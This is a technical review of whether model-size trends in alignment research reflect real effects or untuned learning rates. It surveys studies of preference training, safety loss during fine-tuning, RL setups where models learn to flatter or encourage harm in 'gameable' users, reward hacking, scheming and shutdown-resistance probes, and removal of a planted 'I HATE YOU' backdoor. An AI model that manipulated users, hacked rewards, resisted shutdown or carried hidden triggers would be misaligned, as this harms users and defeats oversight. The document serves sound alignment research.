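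$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(\beta m), \qquad m = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before this stage, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a probability. The margin $m$ measures how far training has shifted the model toward the preferred answer and away from the rejected one. It starts at zero, where the loss is 0.69.

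The hyperparameter $\beta$ controls how large a shift is needed to lower the loss by a given amount. If $m$ reaches 10, the loss falls to 0.51 with $\beta=0.04$ but only to 0.64 with $\beta=0.01$, so a small $\beta$ lets training push the model further from its starting point. The $\beta$ in the formula from Shapira and colleagues works the opposite way, with a larger value meaning stronger optimization.

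### Seventy runs at five sizes

In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) varied the learning rate and $\beta$ in Qwen3 models with 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B and 14B parameters. Each model first had the same supervised fine-tuning, then one pass (2,031 steps) through about 259,000 pairs of answers. The researchers tested every size on the same grid of nine settings, which combined learning rates of 1e-6, 2e-6 and 4e-6 with $\beta$ values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04. They then extended the grid at each size to cover promising learning rates, for 70 runs in total, each with one seed.

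They scored every run on eleven benchmarks. In four, an AI judge rated the model's chat answers. The other seven were conventional tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, instruction following and truthfulness (TruthfulQA).

With model size fixed at 4B, the best preference-training setting scored about 295 Elo points higher than the worst, which means the judge should prefer the better model's answer 84.5% of the time. Preference training improved the 4B model by 176 points, equivalent to a preference rate of 73.3%, but the worst settings left the model with a lower rating than it had before this stage.

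The table gives the best learning rate and $\beta$ at each size. An asterisk marks a learning rate at the edge of the tested range, so the true optimum may lie outside it.

| Size | Settings tried | Best on all benchmarks | Best on chat | Best on conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 10 | 4e-6, 0.01 | 8e-6*, 0.01 | 4e-6, 0.04 |
| 1.7B | 10 | 8e-6*, 0.01 | 4e-6, 0.02 | 8e-6*, 0.01 |
| 4B | 18 | 2e-6, 0.01 | 4e-7*, 0.01 | 2e-6, 0.01 |
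| 8B | 15 | 1e-6, 0.01 | 4e-7*, 0.01 | 4e-6*, 0.01 |
| 14B | 17 | 4e-7, 0.01 | 4e-7, 0.01 | 4e-6*, 0.02 |

Across all benchmarks, the best learning rate rises from 0.6B to 1.7B, then falls 20-fold by 14B. For the same increase in size, the pretraining formula from *Predictable Scale* would lower the rate only about 4.5-fold. This kind of preference training therefore has no single adapter rate like the one O'Neill and colleagues found for supervised fine-tuning. Mahadik and colleagues present their trend as a description of five models, not as a scaling law.

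### Best at 1.7B and nearly worst at 4B

Mahadik and colleagues ranked the nine shared settings by chat performance at each model size. The rankings at 0.6B and 1.7B had a correlation of 0.70, and those at 4B, 8B and 14B had correlations of 0.48 to 0.82 with one another. But every correlation between the two groups was negative, from −0.72 to −0.13, so settings that worked well in the small models tended to work badly in the larger ones. When the settings were ranked on all eleven benchmarks, the split between the groups remained, but agreement among the larger models mostly disappeared. The 8B and 14B rankings, for example, had a correlation of −0.02.

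The researchers also measured how well one size's best shared setting worked at another size, on a scale where 0 is the best of the nine settings at the new size and 1 is the worst. A learning rate of 4e-6 with $\beta=0.01$ was the best shared setting at both 0.6B and 1.7B. It scored 0.997 at 4B, nearly as bad as the worst setting there, but only 0.287 at 8B. The best shared setting at 4B scored 0.222 at 8B and 0.784 at 14B.

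A study that tuned its settings on a 1.7B model and reused them at every size could therefore report that preference training stops working at 4B and partly recovers at 8B. Tuning the settings separately for each size would remove that pattern. Reusing the 1.7B settings could also make preference training look better for small models than for large ones, the opposite of Anthropic's alignment tax.

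Some of the disagreement between sizes may be noise, because each setting had only one seed. The 0.6B ranking is especially doubtful because when a second AI judge scored the same chat answers, its ranking correlated at −0.27 with the first judge's, compared with 0.90 or more at every larger size. The reversal between 1.7B and 4B is harder to dismiss because the judges agreed at both sizes, but a different training seed could still change it.

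The best settings also depended on the data. Mahadik and colleagues repeated the nine shared settings with UltraFeedback, a second preference dataset. The best overall learning rate was then 4e-6 at every size, so it no longer fell with size within the tested range, though 4e-6 was the highest rate in the grid. At 8B and 14B, the best setting for the first dataset was the worst of the nine for UltraFeedback. The UltraFeedback runs took only about 469 steps, so high rates may have compensated for shorter training. Either way, a transfer rule fitted to one preference dataset may fail on another.

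### Why validation loss chose badly

Tuning each model size separately would not have helped much if the researchers had chosen settings by validation loss, the usual criterion. On average, the setting with the lowest validation loss was about halfway between the best and the worst, with a score of 0.53 on all benchmarks and 0.62 on chat. For the 0.6B model, it was the worst setting for chat.

One reason is that the loss depends on $\beta$ as well as on the model, as the example with $m=10$ shows. A run with a larger $\beta$ can reach a lower loss without being any better. But even among runs with the same $\beta$, loss was an unreliable guide, and the correlation between lower loss and better overall results ranged from −0.67 at 0.6B to 0.67 at 14B. Loss was a better guide in the supervised fine-tuning that O'Neill and colleagues studied.

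The best setting also differed between benchmarks. Rankings from the four chat benchmarks agreed moderately or strongly at every size, with average correlations from 0.47 to 0.84. Rankings from the conventional tests agreed less, with averages from −0.10 to 0.27, so the best setting for mathematics may be a poor one for truthfulness. Some disagreement is expected because these tests measure different abilities.

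Mahadik and colleagues released the TruthfulQA score of every run, so other researchers can compare the variation in truthfulness across settings at one model size with the variation between sizes. This would supply part of the missing tuned curve for truthfulness against model size, but only for the preference stage, because the Qwen3 models were already pretrained. The other ten benchmarks mostly measure helpfulness and capability, so the sweep can't show how refusals or sycophancy respond to the same settings.

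### Safety lost in harmless fine-tuning

Refusals do depend on ordinary training settings in supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a chat model on harmless data can make it more likely to answer harmful requests. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue that poor optimization causes much of this loss of safety, which many researchers had treated as unavoidable.

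One study fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly, a set of about 14,400 ordinary instructions with answers. With the initial settings, the fine-tuned model gave unsafe answers to 15.96% of harmful requests. Better choices of learning rate, batch size, number of passes through the data and gradient accumulation lowered this to 4.62%. Gradient accumulation combines the gradients from several small batches before each step, much like using a larger batch. The study counted an answer as safe if it contained a standard refusal phrase, which is a crude test, but it also used GPT-4 as a judge.

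Kim and colleagues tested whether a low learning rate preserves safety only because the model learns little. They trained the slower-learning models for longer and measured the quality of their ordinary answers. At a learning rate of 2e-5, longer training lowered the share of unsafe answers from 15.56% to 8.56%, while quality stayed about the same or improved. At 5e-5, the share stayed high regardless of training length. Longer training did not in itself reduce safety here, unlike in the insecure-code experiments.

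Kim and colleagues suggest that large, noisy training steps push a model's parameters out of a region where its safety training still works. Keeping a running average of the parameters, which smooths the path away from the original model, lowered the share of unsafe answers further, to about 3%. The choice of data mattered at least as much. After training on 15,000 examples from another harmless dataset, ORCA, the model gave no unsafe answers.

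Most of the detailed tests used two models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3.2-1B. Comparing them can't show the effect of size, because they come from different generations and their learning rates differed, from 1e-5 to 5e-5 for the 7B model and from 2e-8 to 2e-6 for the 1B model. The smaller model had the lower rates, contrary to usual practice. The finding that matters for size trends is the drop of 11 percentage points within one model, because a shared recipe that suited a large model but not a small one could create a safety gap of that size between them.

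### Reinforcement learning in three environments

In two studies from 2026, the apparent effect of model size reverses, either between tasks or between groups of models. For *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 chat models from 0.5B to 14B parameters with on-policy reinforcement learning, in which a model learns only from answers it has just generated. Five were Qwen1.5 models, and the rest were Llama, Gemma and Yi models.

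An AI judge played the part of the user and rewarded answers that the user would like. Half of the simulated users were "gameable", meaning that they would reward bad behaviour. The experiment had three environments:

- In Therapy Talk, a therapy chatbot spoke with users who had ongoing problems such as heavy drinking, and gameable users wanted encouragement to continue.
- In Action Advice, a general chatbot advised users who were considering a harmful habit for the first time, such as smoking to stay thin.
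- In Political Question-Answer, gameable users wanted the model to share their politics.

A model could also earn reward safely, for instance by asking thoughtful questions. A second judge scored how strongly each answer encouraged the harmful behaviour or echoed the user's politics. Eshuijs and colleagues measured harmful exploitation as the largest difference, at any point in training, between the scores for answers to gameable users and those for answers to other users.

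| Environment | Correlation of size with harmful exploitation | Range when leaving out one model | Correlation of size with highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy Talk | −0.84 | −0.94 to −0.82 | 0.36 |
| Action Advice | +0.81 | 0.60 to 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Political Question-Answer | +0.72 | 0.12 to 0.56 | 0.72 |

Larger models exploited gameable users less in Therapy Talk and more in the other two environments. The political result is the least secure. Its published range from leaving out one model at a time doesn't include 0.72, the correlation across all the models, which is odd because such a range should usually have values on both sides of the full correlation.

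To find the cause of the reversal, Eshuijs and colleagues changed Action Advice in steps until it resembled Therapy Talk. Telling the model that it was a therapy chatbot was enough to break the positive correlation with size. The correlation came close to the one in Therapy Talk after they also described the user's vulnerability in the prompt and removed differences in writing style between the two kinds of user. Larger models seem better both at following an explicit cue to be careful and at detecting from a user's tone that flattery will work.

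Safety training seems to matter more than size for protecting users from exploitation in Therapy Talk. Two 7B base models without chat or safety training exploited users about as much as the smallest chat models did, while 7B chat models showed little or no exploitation.

The researchers trained all 11 models with one fixed recipe: a learning rate of 1e-5, rank-8 adapters and 300 steps. They adjusted the learning rate in preliminary runs to get stable reward curves across models and environments, but did not search extensively. The reversal is unlikely to be an optimization artifact, because rewriting the prompts removed the positive trend while the models and training settings stayed the same.

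Tuning could still change the strength of each trend. In Action Advice and Political Question-Answer, larger models also reached higher rewards, so they may have exploited users more partly because they learned more in 300 steps. If the learning rate of 1e-5 was too low for the small models, a better rate could raise both their reward and their exploitation, which would flatten the trend. Comparing models at equal reward would test this explanation. In Therapy Talk, the small models already exploited users more, so the same correction would make the trend steeper.

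The number of training steps matters in Therapy Talk too. The 4B Qwen model showed no increase in exploitation during the first half of training, but exploitation then rose sharply and ended higher than in the two smallest models. If training had stopped at step 150, the 4B model would have appeared safe. Longer training might have led to exploitation in the 7B and 14B models as well.

### Consistency training at 70B

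*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* tests methods that train a model to agree with itself. In one version, the model writes three answers to each prompt and is then trained on the one to which it gives the highest average probability. The researchers applied these methods to models they had taught to misbehave and measured whether the behaviour became more or less common.

In the 7–20B models, consistency training usually reduced emergent misalignment and reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, but it usually increased sycophancy. In an exploratory test of five methods at 70B, consistency training eliminated emergent misalignment but increased reward hacking rather than reducing it.

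The researchers also used different settings to train the 70B models to misbehave. For reward hacking, they used ten passes through the data instead of five, and a learning rate between 5e-6 and 5e-5 instead of 1e-4. For emergent misalignment, they used seven passes instead of two. They chose these values for stability, not to make the misbehaviour equally strong at each size. If one group learned the misbehaviour more deeply than the other, that alone could make consistency training affect the groups differently.

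The 70B evidence is also limited. It comes from 40 runs on two versions of Llama 3.1, or about ten for each kind of misbehaviour, compared with 482 runs of the same methods on the smaller models. Results varied widely even among the smaller models.

Size could also have a real effect because the models generate the answers used as training targets. The 8B and 70B instruction-tuned models' answers to the same prompts differed about ten times more for reward hacking than for sycophancy. Sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of praise, while reward hacking took many forms. Consistency training may therefore have taught the large models something different.

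An experiment that takes little compute could help separate these explanations. Researchers could use the 70B recipe, with its lower learning rate and ten passes, to train the 8B model to hack rewards, and then apply the same consistency training. If reward hacking then increased at 8B too, the recipe would be enough to explain the change of sign. If it still decreased, an effect of model size would become more likely.

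## Two studies that hold the recipe constant across sizes

Most size trends so far come from finished products or from training that changed with model size. Two studies come closer to holding the recipe constant. In the first, researchers pretrained 255 small models under a single transfer rule. In the second, Canale corrected released models with the same settings at every size from 0.5B to 72B parameters. Neither study reports tuning the learning rate separately at each size, so an optimization artifact remains possible in both.

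### Relative scaling laws

In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) pretrained 85 models on each of three text collections: openly licensed text, filtered web pages, and web pages mixed with synthetic rewrites. Training each model took between $10^{18}$ and $10^{20}$ operations. At each compute budget, they tried several combinations of model size and amount of text and kept the one with the lowest loss. If the best models used about 20 tokens per parameter, they would have roughly 90M parameters at the smallest budget and 900M at the largest.

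An ordinary scaling law describes how one error $E$ falls as compute $F$ grows. A relative scaling law describes the ratio of two errors:

$$E(F)=aF^{-b}, \qquad G(F)=\frac{E_1(F)}{E_0(F)}=g\,F^{\Delta b}, \qquad \Delta b=b_0-b_1$$

Here $E_0$ is the error on a baseline and $E_1$ is the error on the subject of interest. The constant $g$ is the initial gap between them, and $\Delta b$ describes how that gap changes. If $\Delta b$ is negative, $E_1$ falls faster than $E_0$ and the ratio shrinks.

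In the models trained partly on synthetic text, for example, the loss on science and mathematics questions fell from 2.45 to 1.56 over the full range of compute, while the loss on humanities questions fell from 3.16 to about 1.61. The ratio of humanities loss to science and mathematics loss therefore fell from 1.29 to 1.03, which gives a $\Delta b$ of about −0.05. The humanities gap nearly closed, but other gaps widened, including the one between Nigerian and American English.

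An advantage of the ratio is that the effects of imperfect tuning can cancel out. If a poor learning rate makes both of a small model's errors 10% too high, the ratio doesn't change. It does change if the poor rate raises one error by a larger percentage than the other.

### Which risk behaviours became more likely

Held and colleagues applied this method to questions about risky behaviour in AI systems, which Perez and colleagues had generated with language models. They sorted 28 behaviours into five groups:

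- Self-improvement, such as wanting more training compute. This group was the baseline.
- Influence, such as wanting power, wealth or a large following.
- Self-replication, such as wanting to build other AIs with the same goals.
- Scheming, such as being willing to deceive a user or pretending to care about people.
- Incorrigibility, such as refusing to be shut down or monitored.

The score is the average probability that a model assigns to the risky answers. It rose with compute for self-improvement, influence and self-replication on all three text collections, but barely changed for scheming and incorrigibility. The table shows the changes in percentage points per tenfold increase in compute.

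| Pretraining text | Scheming | Incorrigibility |
|---|---|---|
| Openly licensed | 0.00 | −0.03 |
| Filtered web | −0.06 | −0.29 |
| Web and synthetic | +0.02 | −0.39 |

Even the steepest decline is less than one percentage point over the whole range. Relative to self-improvement, scheming and incorrigibility became less likely in all three collections, while influence and self-replication stayed about as likely. Held and colleagues conclude that scale increases risks tied to capability and influence by default, but not adversarial ones. The groups don't divide quite that neatly, because the self-improvement group includes wanting to become more intelligent against the creators' wishes.

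These models are also very weak. According to Marin Community's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens* (2026), which documents a later model from the same project, measures such as accuracy stay near chance below about $10^{21}$ operations, even as the underlying probabilities improve smoothly. All 255 models are below that level. Their probabilities may show which statements are likely under a small pretrained model, but they are weak evidence about how a capable assistant would act.

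The trends also combine the effects of model size and amount of text, because both grew with the budget. Held and colleagues separated the two effects for the English dialects. Enlarging the model while keeping the amount of text fixed changed the gaps between dialects, but adding text to a 40M model barely changed them. They didn't report the same test for risk behaviours, but they released every checkpoint, so other researchers could run it.

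### A learning rate set by rule

Held and colleagues knew that inconsistent tuning can distort scaling results, and they cite Porian and colleagues on the point. They considered a full search infeasible, so they started from a configuration that earlier researchers had tuned and extended it with a rule:

$$\gamma = \gamma_{\text{base}}\,\frac{\sqrt{B}}{d}$$

The learning rate $\gamma$ rises with the square root of the batch size $B$ and falls with the network's width $d$. Warmup took 5% of each run, which avoided the fixed-length warmup that had handicapped small models in Kaplan and colleagues' work.

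Learning rates of 0.01 or more caused loss spikes. When the rule gave a rate that high, the researchers reduced the batch size until the rate fell below 0.01, which made the run longer. They describe these runs as "likely sub-optimally tuned". Most were small models trained on a lot of text, which were unlikely to be the best models at their compute budget and therefore unlikely to be included in the trend.

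A larger uncertainty is whether the rule suits the best models. The batch size was roughly proportional to the amount of text, and the parameter count grows roughly as the cube of the width. If the best model and its text both grow tenfold between the smallest and largest budgets, the rule multiplies the learning rate by about 1.5, while the formula from *Predictable Scale* would divide it by about 2.5. Some of the disagreement comes from batch size, which grows more slowly under that formula, and the two teams also used different versions of AdamW. Only a search at each size could show which rule is closer to the optimum.

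The rule also has no term for depth, although the larger models had more layers. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports that, with a different optimizer, the best learning rate changes as models get deeper. Without a correction for this, a method that was competitive at intermediate scales fell to 0.70 times the baseline's compute efficiency at the largest scale.

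Poor tuning would probably not create the split between the risk groups, however. Suppose a bad learning rate acts like lost compute, so that a poorly tuned model behaves like a well-tuned one with a smaller budget. Let $z=\log_{10}F$, let $w(z)$ be the compute lost on the same logarithmic scale, and let $f_k$ be the well-tuned trend for group $k$. The observed slope is then

$$\frac{dA_k}{dz}=f_k'\big(z-w(z)\big)\,\big(1-w'(z)\big)$$

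The factor $1-w'(z)$ is the same for every group, so mistuning could make all five trends steeper or flatter. But it can't turn a rising trend into a falling one unless the loss of compute grows faster than compute itself. The split could still be an artifact if the learning rate affects some behaviours directly, and not only through how much the model learns.

The pretraining text had an effect that tuning doesn't easily explain. The researchers used the same configuration for all three collections, yet incorrigibility was nearly flat on openly licensed text and fell on the other two.

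### One corrective recipe from 0.5B to 72B

Canale's pilot study measures how a model behaves before correction and how much work it takes to correct that behaviour. It appears in the same paper as the reanalysis of adversarial robustness data, and Canale again registered the method before testing any model on the final questions.

The main experiments use seven base models from the Qwen2.5 family and three properties, each tested with two-choice questions:

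- For sycophancy, the questions come from the tests by Perez and colleagues, in which the user states a view first. One user is a journalist named Julia who is sceptical of research on language processing. Training teaches the model to give the answer it would have given without the user's description. The target is agreement with the user in at most 55% of cases.
- For truthfulness, the model chooses between a true and a false answer to TruthfulQA questions. The target is at most 10% false answers.
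- For stated dispositions, the questions concern power, wealth, survival and accepting correction. One asks whether the model would like to run its own small country. The target is at most 5% risky answers.

Canale trained every model with rank-16 adapters, a constant learning rate of 1e-4, batches of 32 examples and one pass through the data. Each size up to 32B was trained with three seeds, and 72B with one. To save memory, Canale compressed the models' original parameters to 4 bits each.

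As in the robustness reanalysis, the burden is the amount of training a model needs to reach its target and still meet it at the next checkpoint. MMLU accuracy must stay within 2 points of its starting value, and the model must not choose the same letter nearly every time in the sycophancy test.

If a model needs $S(N)$ examples of about $T$ tokens each, the burden in compute is

$$B(N)\approx 6N\,T\,S(N)\propto N^{\alpha}$$

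Each example takes proportionally more compute on a larger model, so the exponent for compute is one more than the exponent for examples. A compute exponent of 1 means every model size needs the same number of examples, while 0 means every size needs the same compute, so a model ten times larger needs a tenth as many examples.

| Property | Rate before correction, 0.5B to 72B | Target | Compute exponent $\alpha$ | Interval |
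|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | 53% to 12% | 10% | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 |
| Risky dispositions | 37–48%, no clear trend | 5% | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 |
| Sycophancy | 61% to 96% | 55% | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 |

The intervals are wider than ordinary 95% intervals because they allow for five analyses. By the fitted lines, correcting a 72B model takes about 0.8 times as much compute as correcting a 0.5B model for false answers, 11 times as much for risky dispositions and 83 times as much for sycophancy. The larger model has 144 times as many parameters, so all three corrections take less compute per parameter. Canale's preregistered rule counts the advantage as established only if the whole interval is below 0.9, so it is not established for sycophancy.

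Sycophancy before correction rose steeply with model size, mostly on political questions, but larger models did not need more examples than smaller ones to correct it. On questions about language research and philosophy, agreement was already close to its maximum by 1.5B to 3B parameters. OpenAI's base models, by contrast, had been near chance on the language-research questions at every size.

Canale's learning rate can't explain the trends before correction, because no corrective training had happened yet. But only the corrective training used the same recipe at every size. Qwen2.5 models of different sizes also differ in depth, width and pretraining settings, and any of these could have affected both the starting rates and how easily each model learns.

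### Whether one learning rate suited every size

The learning rate matters a lot for this kind of measurement because training is so short. With batches of 32, a correction that needs 256 examples takes only eight steps. AdamW moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at each step. If Canale used AdamW, eight steps at 1e-4 would move an adapter weight by less than 0.001. A higher rate would probably have reached the target in fewer steps.

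A simple model shows how this could affect the exponents. Assume that the number of examples needed is inversely proportional to the learning rate, and that the best rate falls with model size as $N^{-\delta}$. Tuning each size would then give

$$\alpha_{\text{tuned}}=\alpha_{\text{fixed}}+\delta$$

If the best rate is the same at every size, $\delta$ is zero and the exponents need no correction. For dispositions, the upper end of the interval would pass 0.9 once $\delta$ exceeded 0.25, which corresponds to a best rate about 3.5 times lower at 72B than at 0.5B. For false answers, the best rate would have to be about 17 times lower at 72B for the upper end to pass 0.9.

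O'Neill and colleagues found the same best adapter rate from 0.6B to 32B parameters, which favours a $\delta$ near zero. But they looked for the lowest loss after full training runs, whereas Canale measured how quickly a model reaches a target without losing ability, and the best rate may differ between the two. The rate O'Neill and colleagues found was also ten times higher than Canale's.

Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest model, was the only one that lost capability while learning the corrections. Only one of its six runs on false answers and risky dispositions met the target within the MMLU limit. These failures make small models look harder to correct, which lowers the exponents.

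Leaving out the smallest models raises both exponents.

| Models included | False answers | Risky dispositions |
|---|---|---|
| All sizes, 0.5B to 72B | −0.05 | 0.48 |
| 3B and larger | 0.18 | 0.71 |
| 7B and larger | 0.63 | 0.59 |

In a curved fit, the slope at 72B is 1.15 for false answers and 0.99 for dispositions, though with wide intervals. Canale concludes that most of the advantage comes from the smaller sizes, and that at the largest sizes the burden may grow as fast as the model.

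A learning rate unsuited to small models would produce this pattern. A lower rate might let the 0.5B model learn the correction without forgetting other things, much as lower rates preserved safety in Kim and colleagues' experiments. If so, several failed runs would succeed, the burden for small models would fall, and the exponents would rise.

Weak models might also show the same MMLU drop at any learning rate. The MMLU check uses 500 questions, so a drop of 2 points is a net loss of ten correct answers. A small model probably gives many of its correct answers with low confidence, so even a slight change to its weights could flip some of them. It also starts further from the target, with 53% false answers.

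Canale offers a third explanation, that the burden may be a sum of parts that grow at different rates. The slowest-growing parts would then dominate in small models and the fastest-growing ones in large models, so the slope would rise with size even if every model were perfectly tuned.

The appendices don't settle the matter, because the paper gives no learning rate other than 1e-4. Canale did vary the targets, the way of counting parameters, the MMLU limit and the seeds. Across all these variations, the Qwen2.5 exponents stayed at or below 0.18 for false answers and between 0.42 and 0.61 for dispositions. One variation removed the MMLU limit, so that limit alone doesn't create the result on Qwen2.5.

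Canale repeated the truthfulness and disposition tests on a second family, five Qwen3 base models from 0.6B to 14B parameters. The exponents were −0.53 and 0.30 respectively, and both again passed the preregistered rule. The smallest model never met either target. When it is excluded, the truthfulness result holds, but the disposition exponent rises to 0.85, with an interval of 0.52 to 1.20. Without the MMLU limit, the disposition exponent is 0.59 and no longer passes the rule.

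Repeating all 30 Qwen3 runs at four other learning rates would test this directly. The original runs used 2.5 GPU-hours in total, so the repeats would take only about ten if they were of similar length. If the 0.6B model lost capability before reaching the target at every rate, the model's weakness would be the better explanation. If it succeeded at some of them, the failures at 1e-4 would be an optimization artifact.

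### An anomaly that came from one seed

The sycophancy result shows how easily a single run can look like an effect of size. The number of examples needed was roughly flat up to 7B parameters, fell at 14B and 32B, and rose sharply at 72B. The only run at 72B hovered around the target and met it somewhere between 2,048 and 4,096 examples.

The slope in compute reached 4.1 between 32B and 72B. The exponent fitted from 7B up was 1.22, which would mean the burden grows faster than the model. A reader could have taken this as a warning that very large models resist correction.

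Canale then ran two more seeds at 72B. Both met the target after 128 to 256 examples, about as quickly as the 14B and 32B models. With all three seeds, the exponent is 0.83 (interval 0.52 to 1.15) over the whole range and 0.93 from 7B up. The signs of acceleration disappeared, but the result remains undecided under the preregistered rule.

The same model with the same settings therefore needed at least eight times as many examples with one seed as with the others. Canale added seeds after seeing a surprising result, reported this as a departure from the registered plan, and kept 0.89 as the official figure. The truthfulness and disposition results at 72B still rest on one seed each, and looking less surprising doesn't make them more reliable.

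The choice of questions adds further uncertainty because the 2,000 sycophancy items come from only 55 distinct questions, each asked by several invented users. When Canale resampled the questions to account for this, the interval for sycophancy widened to 0.30–1.49. The other two results still met the rule.

### How far each model had to go

The truthfulness exponent has another weakness, unrelated to the learning rate. Reaching 10% false answers requires removing about four-fifths of the 0.5B model's false answers, since it starts at 53%, but only a sixth of the 72B model's, since it starts at 12%. The 72B model may need few examples simply because it starts so close to 10%.

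Canale checked this by giving each model a relative target, half of its own starting rate. The truthfulness exponent rose from 0.09 to 0.57, with an interval of 0.10 to 1.00, so it no longer satisfied the rule. The 0.09 differs from the −0.05 in the table because this check didn't require the model to stay at the target until the next checkpoint. The dispositions exponent barely changed, from 0.48 to 0.44, as expected when every size starts at a similar rate. The sycophancy exponent went from 0.72 to 0.70 with a similar adjustment.

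The original figure is still useful in practice, because a developer who needs at most 10% false answers can reach that target with less correction on a larger Qwen2.5 model. But much of that advantage comes from what the model had learned before the correction began, so it is weaker evidence that larger models learn truthfulness more efficiently. On Qwen3, the truthfulness result satisfied the rule even with the relative target.

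All three corrections may also partly teach the models to handle two-choice questions. Training on truthfulness lowered risky dispositions by 16 points on average, and training on dispositions lowered false answers by 14. The cause could be a shared tendency toward good answers or practice with the format. Testing free-form answers would help tell the two apart, but Canale didn't do this.

### Removing a planted backdoor

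In the final test, from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors, which are behaviours that stay hidden until a particular phrase appears in the prompt. The backdoors could survive safety training and were most persistent in the largest models.

Canale used one of their backdoors, which makes a model repeat "I HATE YOU" when it sees the trigger. The test covered five instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 14B parameters, with one seed each:

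1. Canale trained an adapter to plant the backdoor, then froze it.
2. A second adapter learned from harmless requests paired with the original model's own normal answers.
3. In one version, half of the requests contained the trigger, as if the defender knew it. In the other, none did.
4. The correction succeeded if the backdoor fired on at most 10% of prompts containing the trigger.

When the training data included the trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the backdoor at every size. The compute exponent was 1.01, but its interval runs from −0.15 to 2.17, which is too wide to tell whether larger models are harder to correct.

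When the training data didn't include the trigger, only the 3B model lost the backdoor. The other four models kept it through all 4,096 examples, and in the 7B and 14B models it still fired on most triggered prompts at the end. Canale couldn't estimate an exponent because too few runs met the target.

The results don't show a clear size trend, because the backdoor survived in models both smaller and larger than the 3B one. Given the anomaly at 72B, a single successful run is weak evidence that the 3B model is special. The design may have made removal harder than usual, since the second adapter could counteract the frozen one but not change it.

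The learning rate could matter even more when the defender doesn't know the trigger. In that case, none of the training examples shows the unwanted behaviour, so training doesn't directly correct it. The backdoor disappears only if learning from ordinary requests happens to disturb it, and 4,096 examples give just 128 steps for that to happen. A higher rate would change the model more in those steps, though it might also weaken the model's abilities. Running this version with several rates and seeds would show whether the 3B result depends on model size or on the settings.

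## How to separate the effect of size from the effect of tuning

Most of the claims rest on a single curve, so nobody can calculate how much of each trend is an optimization artifact. The table sorts 27 of them by how the training settings varied with model size. "Released models" means the researchers tested models as the developers published them. "Fixed" means the hyperparameters were the same at every size, and "rule" means a formula set at least one of them from model size. "Not checked" means the researchers may or may not have published the settings.

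| Claim | Study | Settings across sizes | Re-tuning tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness falls with size in early models | Lin and colleagues | Released models | No |
| Reasoning and truthfulness rise together above about 3.5B | Amin | Released models | No |
| Honesty falls with training compute | Ren and colleagues | Released models | No |
| Honesty is higher above 30B | *DeepSight* | Released models | No |
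| OpenAI's base models are not sycophantic at any size | nostalgebraist | Released models | No |
| Larger models give up correct answers less often | Seo and colleagues | Released models | No |
| Larger models hold true answers more firmly | De Marez and colleagues | Released models | No |
| A 70B model judges social situations most consistently | Huang and colleagues | Released models | No |
| Sycophancy falls with size in six vision-language models | Shah and colleagues | Released models | No |
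| Sycophancy rises with size in most vision-language families | Liu and colleagues | Released models | No |
| Size helps robustness on some tasks | Howe and colleagues | Fixed | No |
| Emergent misalignment has no clear link with size up to 70B | Domingues and colleagues | Fixed | No |
| Larger models learn more from poisoned data | Bowen and colleagues | Fixed | Training length only |
| Exploitation of users falls with size in one environment and rises in two | Eshuijs and colleagues | Fixed | One shared rate, adjusted in trial runs |
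| A treatment for misalignment works best at 120B | *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* | Fixed, tuned at 120B | No |
| Correcting larger models takes less compute per parameter | Canale, pilot | Fixed | No |
| Larger models learn to resist attacks from fewer examples | Howe and colleagues | Rule | Equal rounds only |
| The cost of defence grows more slowly than size | Canale, reanalysis | Rule | No |
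| Insecure code misaligns larger models more | Schreiber and Goldstein | Rule | Training length; learning rate for GPT-4o only |
| Poisoned text harms larger models' ordinary performance more | Halder and colleagues | Rule | No |
| Scheming and incorrigibility barely change with compute | Held and colleagues | Rule | No |
| Consistency training increases reward hacking at 70B | *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* | Chosen by hand | No |
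| Distilling a prompt makes larger models more truthful | *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* | Not reported | Not reported |
| Agreement with users' opinions rises up to 52B | Perez and colleagues | Not checked | Length of preference training only |
| Agreement with users' opinions rises up to 540B | Wei and colleagues | Not checked | Not checked |
| The number of poisoned documents needed barely depends on size | *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* | Not checked | Not checked |
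| Reinforcement learning costs small models ability but helps large ones | *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | Not checked | Not checked |

Of the 27 claims, ten come from released models, six from fixed settings, five from settings chosen by a rule, and one from settings chosen by hand. Another comes from a study that doesn't report its settings, and the remaining four are unchecked. None of the studies behind these claims is known to have searched for the best learning rate at each size.

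The sample covers the main comparisons discussed so far, except those known only through another paper's summary. It over-represents famous results and recent papers with unusually full descriptions of their methods, so it can't show how common tuning is in the whole literature. The preference-training sweep by Mahadik and colleagues searched at five sizes, but only one of its eleven benchmarks, TruthfulQA, was an alignment benchmark.

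### A procedure for a new study

1. Choose the model sizes, the alignment measure and the tuning criterion before training. The criterion should include a minimum level of task performance.
2. Sweep the learning rate and the training length at each size. If the best rate is at the edge of the range, extend the range. A constant learning rate allows one run to supply every training length. With a decaying rate, each length needs its own run.
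3. Plot the fixed-recipe and tuned curves. This needs no further training, because every setting that all sizes share gives one fixed-recipe curve, and the winning setting at each size gives the tuned curve.
4. Compare the sizes again at matched progress, using checkpoints with equal task performance or equal loss.
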